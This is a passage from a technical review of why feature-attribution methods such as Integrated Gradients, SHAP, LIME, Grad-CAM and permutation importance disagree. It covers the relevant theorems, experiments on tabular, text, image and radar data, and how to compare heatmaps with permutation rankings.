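Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, explain disagreement by treating eight methods as versions of one procedure. Each method approximates the model $f$ near an input $x_0$ with a simple model $g$ from a class $\mathcal{G}$, here the linear models, and reports the coefficients. The best approximation is

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; E_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}} \; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

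where $\xi$ is a random change to the input, $\mathcal{Z}$ is the neighbourhood from which the changes come, and $\ell$ is a loss that measures how far $g$ is from $f$. SmoothGrad's neighbourhood is its random noise, and the plain gradient is the limit as that noise shrinks to nothing. Integrated Gradients multiplies the whole input by a random number between 0 and 1. LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion switch features on and off, but give different weights to the combinations. The loss compares either the outputs of $f$ and $g$ or their gradients.

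*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses an example to show how much the neighbourhood matters. The function $1 - e^{-5x}$ rises steeply from zero and is almost flat by $x = 1$. Its gradient there is 0.034, while Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives 0.993, the whole rise. If the model also contains a term $0.5z$, with $z = 1$, the gradient ranks $z$ first and Integrated Gradients ranks $x$ first. Both rankings are correct, because tiny changes in $x$ have almost no effect on the output but removing $x$ has a large one.

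Han and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem about such approximations. Let $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ be the smallest worst-case error that any simple model in $\mathcal{G}$ can achieve over all possible inputs. However accurate an explanation is in one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$. To prove this, they find the input where the explanation is most wrong and use the points on the straight line from $x_0$ to that input as the second neighbourhood.

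The theorem is limited because the second neighbourhood may include inputs that nobody would ask about. It also does not quantify how much two methods will disagree in the neighbourhoods people use. If the model is linear, $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ is zero and the theorem imposes no constraint.

Researchers disagree about what an attribution should be even for linear models, where every quantity is known. Han and colleagues recommend choosing a method that recovers the model whenever the model belongs to the simple class. On continuous data, the gradient and SmoothGrad pass this test because they return the coefficients of a linear model. Integrated Gradients, LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion fail it because they return each coefficient multiplied by its input. Koenen and Wright, by contrast, think the ideal scores for a linear model are proportional to $\beta x$, and that gradients are the wrong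 standard for methods that divide up the output.

The two groups also gave different scores in experiments. Han and colleagues trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, and explained its predictions for 100 test cases. The gradient and SmoothGrad gave similar scores, and the other five methods resembled one another. The researchers then evaluated the methods by altering the features each one ranked lowest and measuring how much the prediction changed. Methods that multiply by the input did best when the researchers set features to zero, and the gradient methods did best when they added random noise. This kind of evaluation therefore favours methods that use the same neighbourhood as the evaluation.

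The eight methods include neither Grad-CAM nor permutation importance. Permutation importance is global, and Han and colleagues exclude Grad-CAM because they group it with methods whose attributions can be independent of the model.

### Interactions between features

Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, use a framework that does include permutation importance. They trace disagreement to two sources: interactions between features, and correlations between features, which matter when methods fill in missing values differently. To illustrate interactions, they use the model $3x_1x_2 + x_3 + 2x_4$, whose features all average zero. When all four features equal 1, the scores depend on what a method does with the product $3x_1x_2$:

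| Treatment of the interaction | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignored | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Divided equally, as in SHAP | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Counted in full for both features | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The feature $x_4$ ranks first in the top two rows and third in the last. Permutation importance includes the full effect of an interaction in each feature's score, because shuffling either feature disrupts the whole product.

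Herbinger and colleagues prove that if two methods differ only in how they treat interactions, the difference between a feature's two scores is a weighted sum of the interactions that involve it, so without interactions the scores are identical. This suggests dividing the data into regions where interactions are weak. In their example, $x_2$ is either 1 or -1. When it is 1, the product is $3x_1$, and all three treatments give $x_1$ the same score.

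They tried this on models that predict hourly bicycle rentals. A decision tree split the data into at most eight regions, using features such as the hour and whether it was a working day. Within these regions, the difference between permutation importance and a version that ignores interactions was only 3% to 6% of its original size, depending on the model. These percentages refer to scores, so some rankings may still have differed where scores were close. Herbinger and colleagues count a difference between two methods as disagreement only if both are local or both are global, so by their definition Grad-CAM, which is local, can't disagree with permutation importance, which is global.

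### An impossibility theorem

The results so far are compatible with every method being right about something. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what people can infer from attribution scores, and its conclusions are much less reassuring. A rejected loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would raise the model's output, and a hospital may want to know whether a model reacts to a watermark on an X-ray. Both questions concern how the output changes when one feature moves within some range around its current value.

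The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, for any model that is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

The setting must also meet two conditions. The baseline must include some values outside the range in question, which a black image or a training dataset nearly always does. The class of possible models must include models that behave in each of the two ways the user wants to tell apart and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Moderately sized networks with rectifiers meet this second condition.

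Now suppose that someone uses only the attributions to decide between two behaviours, such as "the score rises with income" and "the score falls with income". Let specificity be the probability of correctly recognizing the first behaviour, and sensitivity the probability of correctly recognizing the second, each for the least favourable model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

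No rule based on the attributions can guarantee better results than tossing a coin, which scores 0.5 on both, or always giving the same answer, which scores 1 on one and 0 on the other.

A feature can receive the same attribution in two models that respond in opposite ways to a small change in it. Suppose a lender's model uses only income, the applicant earns $50,000 and the baseline is $20,000. Two possible models both give a score of 0.6 at $50,000 and 0.4 at $20,000, so every complete method assigns income an attribution of 0.2. In one model the score is rising at $50,000, and in the other it has passed its peak and is falling, so the applicant should get opposite advice in the two cases. For methods that are also linear, the same argument applies to models that add the effects of other features.

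Bilodeau and colleagues prove their theorem by constructing, for any local behaviour and any attribution, a model with that behaviour to which every complete and linear method gives that attribution. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can therefore agree perfectly and still provide no information about the model's behaviour near the input. The theorem limits what anyone can infer from complete and linear methods, whether or not they agree, so Sarpong and Commey misread it when they cite it as proof that disagreement between methods is unavoidable.

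The theorem doesn't cover several cases. If the model is linear, most methods identify its behaviour correctly. The gradient reliably detects whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature. Grad-CAM's scores don't add up to a difference in output, so it isn't complete and the theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem also doesn't apply to running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether a model reacts to a group of ten features, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%, if the output can't change too abruptly. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

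The theorem concerns the least favourable model, and training may rarely produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that their theory doesn't rule this out, but they prove that for a very simple family of models, $ax^n - x$ with a random coefficient $a$, the sign of the attribution is wrong between 25% and 50% of the time under certain baselines. They also trained ten networks on each of eight ordinary datasets and moved individual features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted the effects of these changes little better than chance in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the five tabular datasets, but every method was close to chance on the three image datasets.

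The image result concerns single pixels, and few people would ask what happens if one pixel becomes slightly brighter. It doesn't show that attributions are equally uninformative about whole objects. The experiments on tabular data are harder to dismiss, because many users want to know the effect of a small change in one column.

Other work reaches similar conclusions from different assumptions. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) concludes that a single local explanation provides no information about a complex model unless its developer asserts that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable nearby. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) derives an impossibility result for very simple functions with just one group of correlated features and proposes scoring groups of features instead.

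### Checking a disagreement

Sarpong and Commey conclude from their survey of attribution methods that all of them depend on assumptions. Each requires a choice about what it means for a feature to be absent, what the baseline is, which path leads from the baseline to the input, how to alter the input, or how to pass a score back through the network. They propose that disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share these choices, and otherwise reflects differences in the choices. They suggest four steps for investigating a disagreement, which can be applied to methods such as Integrated Gradients and Kernel SHAP on a network that classifies photographs.

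Before comparing two methods, an investigator checks that they explain the same output and score the same features. One may explain the raw class score and the other the probability. If a bright background raises the scores of all classes equally, it can get a large attribution for the raw score but none for the probability, which depends only on differences between scores. A ranking of pixels also can't be compared with a ranking of regions until someone adds up the pixel attributions in each region.

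The next step is to compare the methods' baselines and how they treat absent features. Integrated Gradients might start from a black image, while Kernel SHAP fills in missing regions from other photographs. Integrated Gradients then gives dark parts of the photograph scores near zero because they barely differ from the baseline, while Kernel SHAP may score them highly. The remedy is to rerun both methods with the same baseline.

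The third step is to measure the approximation error by rerunning each method with a much larger computing budget. Integrated Gradients approximates an integral with a sum over steps. For the function $1 - e^{-5x}$, the exact answer is 0.993. Taking the gradient at the end of each step gives 0.034 with one step, 0.87 with 20 and 0.98 with 200. Kernel SHAP's error comes from sampling the combinations of features.

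The investigator should report a substantive disagreement only if the methods match in all these respects. This order makes sense because the early checks take little work and can explain a large difference. Few comparisons will pass every check, because two methods that share every choice are usually the same method. For instance, Kernel SHAP equals the exact Shapley value when every combination of features is included, and one common form of layer-wise relevance propagation equals gradient times input in a network with rectifiers and no constant terms. Any difference that remains in such a case must come from sampling, rounding or a programming error.

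The principle behind the protocol is also too strict, because disagreement can be informative about the model when two methods differ in exactly one known respect. Take $f = x_1^2x_2$ at the point (1, 1), with a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ two thirds and $x_2$ one third, while the Shapley value for the same output and baseline gives each a half. The two methods would give identical scores in a model without interactions, so the difference proves that this model contains one. Agreement doesn't rule out an interaction, since both methods give each feature a half for $x_1x_2$. When methods differ in several ways at once, comparing them can't show which difference matters.

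### Whether disagreement means that a method is wrong

A disagreement between two methods shows that at least one of them is wrong only if both rankings are meant to measure the same thing, there is a single correct ranking, and the calculations are accurate enough for the difference to be real.

The two rankings for the linear model $3a + b$ order the inputs by different quantities, effect per unit and contribution to accuracy. They seem to conflict only because both quantities are called "importance".

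Even a shared question may not have a single correct answer. For $x_1^2x_2$, the output rises from 0 to 1 only if both features are present, and nothing else about the model determines how to divide the credit. One can reasonably prefer the Shapley value because it treats features symmetrically when it adds them one at a time, or Integrated Gradients because it follows a straight path, but neither preference can be checked against the model.

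Rankings can also disagree because they were calculated inaccurately. In the SHAP experiments of Hwang and colleagues, runs of the same method often disagreed about the most important feature. When two runs disagree, at least one ranking differs from the exact result because the sample was too small. It would be a mistake to blame the method for this error, or to conclude that another method is better because it disagrees.

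The inference is sound when the user asks a definite question. Suppose an applicant asks whether a $1,000 rise in income or a $1,000 cut in debt would improve the score more. Unless the two tie, only one answer is correct, so if two methods rank income and debt in opposite orders, at least one will mislead the applicant, even if it calculates its own quantity perfectly. Two methods that agree may also both mislead, as the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues shows. The lender can answer the applicant's question without an attribution method by running the model once with each change and comparing the scores.

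## Different methods applied to the same network

If attribution methods disagree mainly because they measure different things, methods that measure similar things should agree on real networks. Krishna and colleagues ran the best-known test of this, using six methods: the gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, LIME and Kernel SHAP.

They used two tabular datasets. COMPAS describes 4,937 criminal defendants by seven features, such as age and number of earlier crimes, and labels each as high or low risk. German Credit describes 1,000 loan applicants by 20 features. On each dataset they trained four models: a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and gradient-boosted trees. For text, they trained an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, to sort sentences from news articles by topic. For images, they used ResNet-18, a convolutional network already trained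 on ImageNet. Trees have no gradients, so they could compare only LIME and Kernel SHAP on the tree models.

### Tables and text

Calculation error probably explains little of the disagreement on tabular data. For methods that rely on sampling, Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the scores stopped changing much. On COMPAS, Kernel SHAP covered all 128 combinations of the seven features, so its values were exact.

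On the COMPAS neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative Spearman's rho for some individual defendants. With only seven features, rho between unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of 0.41, so two methods that agree modestly on average can easily have a negative rho for a single defendant.

On every model where gradients exist, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients. Each method disagreed strongly with both methods in the other pair. This split is expected in theory because, in a linear model, the first pair scores features by the coefficient $\beta$ and the second, with a baseline of zero, by $\beta x$. Logistic regression only multiplies each method's scores by a positive number, which doesn't change the rankings, so all the disagreement between the two pairs on that model comes from multiplying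 by the input.

The methods disagreed about as much on the neural networks as on the logistic regressions, or more. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models are harder to approximate, so different methods make different mistakes. But methods can also disagree on a complex model without making mistakes, because they describe it over different neighbourhoods.

They also found more disagreement on German Credit than on COMPAS, and more still on text, and suggest that disagreement may grow with the number of features. Some of this trend comes from the measures. Rank agreement, one of those they cite, averages $1/n$ for random rankings of $n$ features, whatever the value of $k$. That is 0.14 for COMPAS, 0.05 for German Credit and about 0.02 for a sentence of 44 words, the average length in the news dataset. A rank agreement of 0.1 is thus below chance on COMPAS but more than four times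 chance on text. Rho doesn't have this problem, and on text LIME's correlations with the other methods were still 0.4 to 0.6.

The pairs of methods that agreed also differed between tables and text. The gradient and gradient times input disagreed strongly on the tables, but on text they shared 61% of their top 11 words, compared with about 25% for random rankings. Integrated Gradients correlated better with the other gradient methods than with LIME or Kernel SHAP. Methods that are interchangeable on tabular data may therefore not be interchangeable on text.

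### The size of the features

On 1,449 photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP scored whole regions, and the average rho between them was 0.90. The gradient methods scored single pixels, and the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. Krishna and colleagues conclude that disagreement could vary greatly with feature size.

Their comparison can't show this, because the methods changed along with the features. LIME and Kernel SHAP work similarly, so their attributions should be similar at any feature size. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had already disagreed on COMPAS, which has seven features. The regions also followed the outlines of labelled objects, so most photographs had only a few regions to rank.

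Feature size can still have a large effect by itself. Suppose two methods give every pixel a score made up of a regional value, which both methods share, and noise that is independent for each pixel and method. Let $S$ be the variance of the regional values and $N$ the variance of the noise. Averaging the scores over the $m$ pixels of each region divides the noise variance by $m$, so the linear correlations between the two methods are

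$$r_{\text{pixel}} = \frac{S}{S+N}, \qquad r_{\text{region}} = \frac{S}{S+N/m}$$

If the noise has 99 times the variance of the regional values, the correlation between two methods' pixel scores is 0.01. Averaging the scores over regions of 1,000 pixels raises the correlation to 0.91. Two methods can therefore seem unrelated when compared pixel by pixel and still agree closely about which regions of the image matter.

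Averaging helps only if the differences between methods are noise. If one method consistently scores dark regions near zero and the other doesn't, the difference remains after averaging. A fair test would average the pixel scores of Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad within the regions that LIME used, then compare all four methods on the same features.

### Attention and the BiLSTM

Researchers who work on text had already argued for several years about whether attention weights agree with other attribution methods. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) trace the argument to *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) by Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should rank the words much as established attribution methods do. They used a BiLSTM, which reads a text in both directions, with an attention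 layer on top. They found a low Kendall's tau between the attention weights and two simple methods, gradient times input and leaving out one word at a time, and took this as evidence against attention as an explanation.

Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. According to Neely and colleagues, Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that claims about attention are stronger when the network needs attention to solve the task. Neely and colleagues tested whether the BiLSTM needed attention by giving every word the same weight, and it lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on each of five tasks. A low correlation in such a network is weak evidence against attention in general, because the network barely depends on its attention weights. The test isn't conclusive, since a network trained with equal weights may learn to solve the task in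 another way.

Other researchers adopted Jain and Wallace's test, and some presented a higher correlation with Integrated Gradients as evidence that they had made attention more faithful. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) examined whether the established methods would pass the test themselves. They compared LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, GradientSHAP, DeepSHAP and attention on a BiLSTM like Jain and Wallace's and on DistilBERT, a small transformer. Two of the five datasets involve judging whether a film review is positive (SST-2, with single sentences, and IMDb, with longer reviews). The other three (MNLI, SNLI and Quora) involve judging the relation between two texts, such as whether one sentence implies another. The researchers trained each network three times on each dataset and explained 500 test examples per run.

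For DistilBERT they used attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers into one score per word. These are the average values of tau for some of the pairs on SST-2:

| Methods compared | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP | 0.81 | 0.04 |
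| LIME and Integrated Gradients | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Attention and Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Attention and DeepLIFT | 0.14 | 0.13 |

In the first row, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT ordered about 93% of word pairs the same way on the BiLSTM but only 52% on DistilBERT. Chance agreement would be 50%. The two networks had similar accuracy (83% and 84%). On DistilBERT, the standard deviation of tau across sentences was 0.19, close to the 0.16 expected for unrelated rankings of 20 words.

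DistilBERT and the BiLSTM differ in more than architecture, so the transformer design may not be the only reason for the lower agreement on DistilBERT. DistilBERT has 67 million parameters against the BiLSTM's 13 million, and it was pretrained on a large body of text. The task also matters. On the BiLSTM, tau between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT was 0.87 on SST-2 and 0.73 on IMDb, but only 0.50, 0.29 and 0.25 on the three datasets with paired texts, a drop of up to 0.62 with no change in architecture.

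Some of the disagreement on DistilBERT may be sampling error. GradientSHAP is closely related to Integrated Gradients but takes gradients at random points between the baseline and the input. If those gradients vary a lot, a small sample gives a poor estimate, which would help explain why tau between the two methods fell from 0.97 to 0.50.

GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP are both meant to approximate Shapley values, yet the tau between their rankings on DistilBERT was 0.04. Neely and colleagues say this shows that the methods aren't interchangeable, not that either is wrong. But if the two use the same baselines, they are estimating the same numbers, so at least one of two nearly unrelated rankings must be far from correct.

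### Whether agreement can validate a method

Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using rank correlation to judge attention-based explanations. They give three reasons, which are not equally strong.

They argue that attention can't be expected to agree with established methods if those methods don't agree with one another. This is convincing for DistilBERT. When closely related pairs such as Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP are left out, the established methods had an average tau of 0.11 with each other and 0.17 with attention. By Jain and Wallace's standard, attention would be a better explanation than the methods used to judge it.

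The argument is weaker for the BiLSTM, where the same averages were 0.43 and 0.18. On SST-2, LIME agreed far better with Integrated Gradients than with attention, even though LIME and Integrated Gradients work quite differently. Its tau with attention was 0.13. Attention was the outlier there, as Jain and Wallace had found. This may be because the network hardly relies on attention, or because the weights apply to hidden states that already mix information from several words. Either would be a reason not to read the weights as scores for individual words.

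Neely and colleagues also argue that explanations can look alike even when their rankings are uncorrelated. They show heatmaps from six methods for one SST-2 sentence on DistilBERT. Nearly all the methods highlight the word "technically", and the maps look fairly similar, but the average tau is 0.01.

This is mainly an objection to giving every pair of words equal weight. In a 20-word sentence, if two methods share only their top word and rank the rest in unrelated orders, their average tau will be 0.10. If they share their top three words in the same order, the average is only 0.28. Giving more weight to the top words would raise the score, but not necessarily to strong agreement, since one bright word can make two heatmaps look similar when they have little else in common. Krishna and colleagues also found substantial disagreement on text with top-k measures.

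Their last reason is that a single ideal ranking may not exist. If two words in a pair of sentences contradict each other, neither is obviously more important. In one of their examples, the first sentence says that many more people still need help and the second says that 10,000 people still need it. The methods highlight different words, with an average tau of 0.05, and none of the rankings is clearly right.

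This is the strongest of the three because it doesn't depend on a particular network or measure. It agrees with the theoretical results on linear models and interactions, where several rankings can each be correct about a different quantity. A low correlation with Integrated Gradients therefore can't show that attention is wrong, and a high one can show that attention is right only if someone has separately established that Integrated Gradients is right for that network and question.

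In 2021 they recommended diagnostic tests of each method instead, and accepted rank correlation as an evaluation only where the correct ranking is known. In 2022 they added that people should check whether explanations match human intuition. But a network may classify reviews by a word that no human would consider relevant, and a faithful explanation would then look wrong. An explanation that matches intuition is therefore plausible, but it may not show what the network uses.

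These results are dated, since DistilBERT was a small model even in 2021 and was only used to assign one of a few labels. The experiments show that two methods can agree on one network and barely agree on another, but the figures shouldn't be applied to the large language models of 2026.

### Summaries of news articles

In *Explainable News Summarization*, Aswani and Shetty (2024) studied two transformers that write summaries rather than classify text. They used BART on BBC articles from the XSum dataset and PEGASUS on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. For 500 articles from each dataset, they added up word scores to get a score for each sentence, then compared attention, DeepLIFT, GradientSHAP and LIME.

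Attention was no longer the outlier. On XSum, attention and DeepLIFT had the highest correlation of any pair, with a rho of 0.64, while attention and LIME had a rho of 0.10. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, attention and DeepLIFT had a rho of 0.38. LIME correlated poorly with the other methods on both datasets, although Krishna and colleagues had found that it agreed most with the rest. Which method disagrees most with the others therefore depends on the network, the task, the features and which methods are compared.

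Aswani and Shetty then tried to reduce the disagreement by grouping each article's sentences by meaning and explaining each group separately. The overlap between the methods' top four sentences rose, going from 0.33 to 0.67 for attention and GradientSHAP on the CNN and Daily Mail articles. They concluded that the disagreement had fallen significantly.

The increase may be mostly due to chance. Two random rankings share 20% of their top four sentences on average when there are 20 sentences to rank, and 67% when there are six. Rho, which isn't affected in this way, didn't improve, and for attention and DeepLIFT on XSum it fell from 0.64 to 0.43. Explaining a group of sentences separately also changes the text that the network reads, so the explanations no longer concern the original summary.

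### Vision Transformers and variants of Grad-CAM

In *Explainability in AI-Based Applications* (2024), Grobrügge, Mishra and colleagues compared six methods on one Vision Transformer, using photographs from ten easily recognized ImageNet classes. LIME and Kernel SHAP alter the image, Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP use gradients, and Attention Rollout and Beyond Attention use attention weights. The researchers set negative scores to zero, turned each map into a mask of highlighted areas and measured how much the masks overlapped. They found surprisingly little overlap overall, but more between LIME and Kernel SHAP and between Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP.

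Even within a family, agreement was limited. Kernel SHAP's masks covered 61% of the area that LIME highlighted. Whether that is high depends on the size of the masks, because a mask that covers half the picture will contain half of any other mask by chance. The same problem affects the observation that Beyond Attention's masks tend to lie inside those of the other methods. Beyond Attention highlights small areas and Attention Rollout large ones, so some nesting would occur even if the two had nothing in common.

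Grobrügge and colleagues suggest that disagreement between methods from different families can increase confidence in the features they identify. This is hard to defend, because disagreement alone can't show whether the different highlights reveal different aspects of the network's behaviour or are artefacts of the methods.

Methods with a common origin can also differ considerably. Syed, Anderssen and colleagues (2023), in *Weakly supervised semantic segmentation for MRI*, trained convolutional networks to distinguish scans of fresh cod fillets from scans of fillets that had been frozen and thawed. They hoped that the heatmaps would show where freezing had damaged the tissue. All the networks were at least 99% accurate on test images. On each one, they compared Grad-CAM with several variants:

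- Grad-CAM++ uses only positive gradients and gives some locations more weight than others when it combines them.
- Score-CAM doesn't use gradients. It masks the image with each feature map and weights the map by the class score that results. Faster Score-CAM does this for only ten of the maps.
- Layer-CAM gives each location its own weight and combines several layers.

They marked every pixel with at least half the maximum score as damaged and calculated the average overlap (IoU) between the methods for each scan. The median across scans was 0.93 for Xception, 0.92 for Inception v3, 0.84 for Inception v4, 0.83 for DenseNet121 and 0.61 for ResNet-50. The same methods thus agreed closely on one network and much less on another that was equally accurate.

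However, the IoU depends on how much of the scan the methods mark. Syed and colleagues note that the marked regions were much larger for Xception and the two Inception networks than for ResNet-50. Two unrelated masks have an expected IoU of about 0.82 if each covers 90% of the scan, but about 0.18 if each covers 30%. Without this chance baseline for each network, it isn't clear whether the methods agreed better on Xception or just marked nearly all of the scan. Rank correlation would not have needed a threshold to decide which pixels count as marked.

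Damaged tissue loses liquid, so Syed and colleagues also checked whether fillets with larger marked regions had lost more. On Xception, the size of the regions marked by Faster Score-CAM correlated with liquid loss at a rho of 0.71. On Inception v3, where the methods agreed with each other nearly as well, most of them showed no significant positive correlation. The methods could therefore agree on a region whose size didn't reflect the damage.

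### One method with different settings

Attributions can disagree even when they come from the same method. In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) applied a form of occlusion to a single U-Net that finds floodwater in satellite radar images by labelling each pixel as water or background. They scored each patch by how much covering it lowered the predicted probability of water in the rest of the area that the network had labelled as water. They varied only the size, shape and filling of the patches.

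How the patches were filled could change which parts of the image seemed important. When Schlegel and Hänsch filled patches with the lowest value in the image, land generally scored higher than water. Water looks dark in radar images, so a very dark patch stands out on land but makes less difference on water. When they used the average value of the background instead, water usually dominated the map and land scored near zero. The water counted as evidence for the prediction in some images and against it in others. Shuffling the pixels within each patch gave the highest scores along the shoreline, because shuffling there mixes water with land.

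Scores also rose with patch size, simply because larger patches changed more of the image. A large square over a narrow river also covers the land on both sides, so its score combines the effects of water and land. A patch that follows the river's outline can give the same river quite a different score. Larger features improved agreement in the pixel example by averaging out noise, but here they can hide a real difference between water and land.

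Three of the five fillings gave broadly similar maps: the average background value, a value sampled from the patch's surroundings, and a patch from another image. Most of the images are mainly land, so all three usually replace a patch with something that looks like land. Their agreement is therefore not independent confirmation.

Schlegel and Hänsch also tested the maps by deleting regions in order of importance. If a map is faithful, the network's performance should fall early. They measured performance with the Dice score, which compares the predicted water with the true water and is 1 for a perfect match. With maps based on the lowest value, the score stayed near 0.8 until they had deleted most of the image, so the regions ranked highest in those maps mattered little. The maps based on average background did much better on two of their five image groups. In one of these, the score fell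 to about 0.3 after they had deleted 10% of the regions. In the other three groups, the score again fell late.

However, the test favours some maps over others, because the researchers deleted water by replacing it with the average background value, the same replacement that had produced the better maps. Han and colleagues had found the same kind of bias on tabular data. Schlegel and Hänsch had first tried deleting regions by adding random noise, but the network then labelled the altered regions as water regardless of what they had contained.

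## Grad-CAM and permutation importance compared directly

Very few studies measure how well Grad-CAM and permutation importance agree on the same network, and the correlations they report range from about zero to 0.87. The main obstacle is that Grad-CAM gives a heatmap for each image, while permutation importance gives each feature one score for a whole dataset. To correlate the two, a researcher must first turn the heatmaps into scores for the same features that permutation importance shuffles, and most of the decisions made in doing so can change the correlation.

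### Choosing units

Both methods need to score the same units. Single pixels are a poor choice because a photograph has thousands of them and exchanging one rarely affects a prediction. Good units are hard to find because they must mean the same thing in every example, so that exchanging them between examples makes sense, and must also have a location in the network's late feature maps, so that Grad-CAM can score them.

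Fixed patches always have a location. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* divides each image into 196 square patches and shuffles each patch across images. Chest X-rays show the body in roughly the same position, so a given patch usually contains the same part of the chest. In pet photographs, the same patch may contain an ear in one picture and a sofa in the next. Named objects such as "chair" have a stable meaning, but someone has to outline them in every image before Grad-CAM can score them. A patient's age may affect how an X-ray looks, but it has no location in the image.

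Grad-CAM and permutation importance can't be compared on how they rank sensor channels, even though a channel is much like a column of tabular data. *A Machine Learning Tutorial for Operational Meteorology, Part II* (2022) ranks whole channels of weather images, such as infrared and water vapour, by permutation importance. Grad-CAM can't rank those channels because it gives each location a single score that all of them share. Many convolutional networks also mix all the input channels in their first layer, so the late feature maps no longer keep them separate.

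Reshaping an ordered input into an image can break up its order before Grad-CAM is applied. *Turning spectra into images improves plant trait retrieval with 2D-CNNs* (2026) reshapes the light reflected by plants, measured in 1,721 wavelength bands, into a square image. If each row holds 42 bands, one cell of Grad-CAM's 7 × 7 grid covers six neighbouring bands on each of six rows. A single bright cell then maps back onto the spectrum as six separate spikes, 42 bands apart. The researchers saw this comb pattern and ranked the bands with Integrated Gradients instead.

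### Turning heatmaps into a ranking

Once the units are fixed, the researcher averages the Grad-CAM scores of the cells that each unit covers, and then averages over images. For unit $u$ and $N$ images,

$$G_u = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|R_{iu}|}\sum_{p \in R_{iu}} L_{i,p}$$

where $R_{iu}$ is the set of cells that the unit covers in image $i$, and $L_{i,p}$ is the Grad-CAM score of cell $p$. A unit that is missing from an image counts as zero.

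Small changes to this formula can reorder the units. Suppose a network classifies street scenes, and permutation importance ranks four objects in the order car, sign, road, tree. Cars cover 8 heatmap cells and appear in 50% of the images. Signs cover 2 cells and appear in 10%, roads cover 20 and appear in 90%, and trees cover 10 and appear in 60%. The table gives three reasonable ways to summarize the same heatmaps.

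| Grad-CAM summary | Sign | Car | Road | Tree | Tau with permutation importance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average over images that contain the object | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Average over all images | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Sum over the object's cells, averaged over all images | 0.18 | 2.40 | 5.40 | 1.20 | 0 |

None of these summaries matches permutation importance exactly. If an object appears in a share $q$ of images, shuffling its presence changes a share $2q(1-q)$ of them. That share is 18% for both the sign, which is rare, and the road, which is nearly always present, but the average over all images weights the two very differently. The sum has the advantage of covering the whole object, whatever its size, as shuffling does. The researcher should choose a summary before seeing any correlations, because otherwise it is tempting to pick the one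 that agrees best.

Grad-CAM scores also depend on the class chosen. If an object counts for a class in half the images and equally against it in the other half, its average signed Grad-CAM score is zero. The usual rectifier removes negative scores, so only the supporting half contributes. Permutation importance can reflect both halves, because permuting the object lowers the network's accuracy either way. Many programs also rescale each heatmap so that its highest value is 1. An image with hardly any evidence for the class then gets as much weight as one with a lot, so it is better to average the original values.

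### Shuffling the same units

Permutation importance exchanges each unit's content between images while keeping that content intact. *A Machine Learning Tutorial for Operational Meteorology, Part II* also shuffles the pixels within each image before shuffling the images. This destroys the shapes of clouds as well as their connection with the label, so the score includes the network's reliance on ordinary spatial structure.

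Permutation importance is closer to Grad-CAM when it measures the change in the network's output instead of the loss of accuracy. In the earlier example of doctors and nurses, hairstyle affected the predictions but had no permutation importance on test pictures where it was unrelated to occupation. Hairstyle would have scored highly if the researchers had measured how much the predicted probability changed. The correlation with Grad-CAM would probably rise, but only because permutation importance would no longer measure the loss of accuracy, as Breiman's version does.

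Correlated units cause a more serious problem. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, simulated an outcome that is a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features had a weight of 1, the ninth 1.2 and the tenth 1.5. When all features were independent, linear models, random forests and small neural networks gave the same permutation ranking, which matched the weights. Hooker and Mentch then gave the first two features a correlation of 0.9 without changing anything else. The linear models kept the correct ranking, but the forests and neural networks placed the two correlated features above the three others with the same weight, and often above the ninth feature, whose weight is larger.

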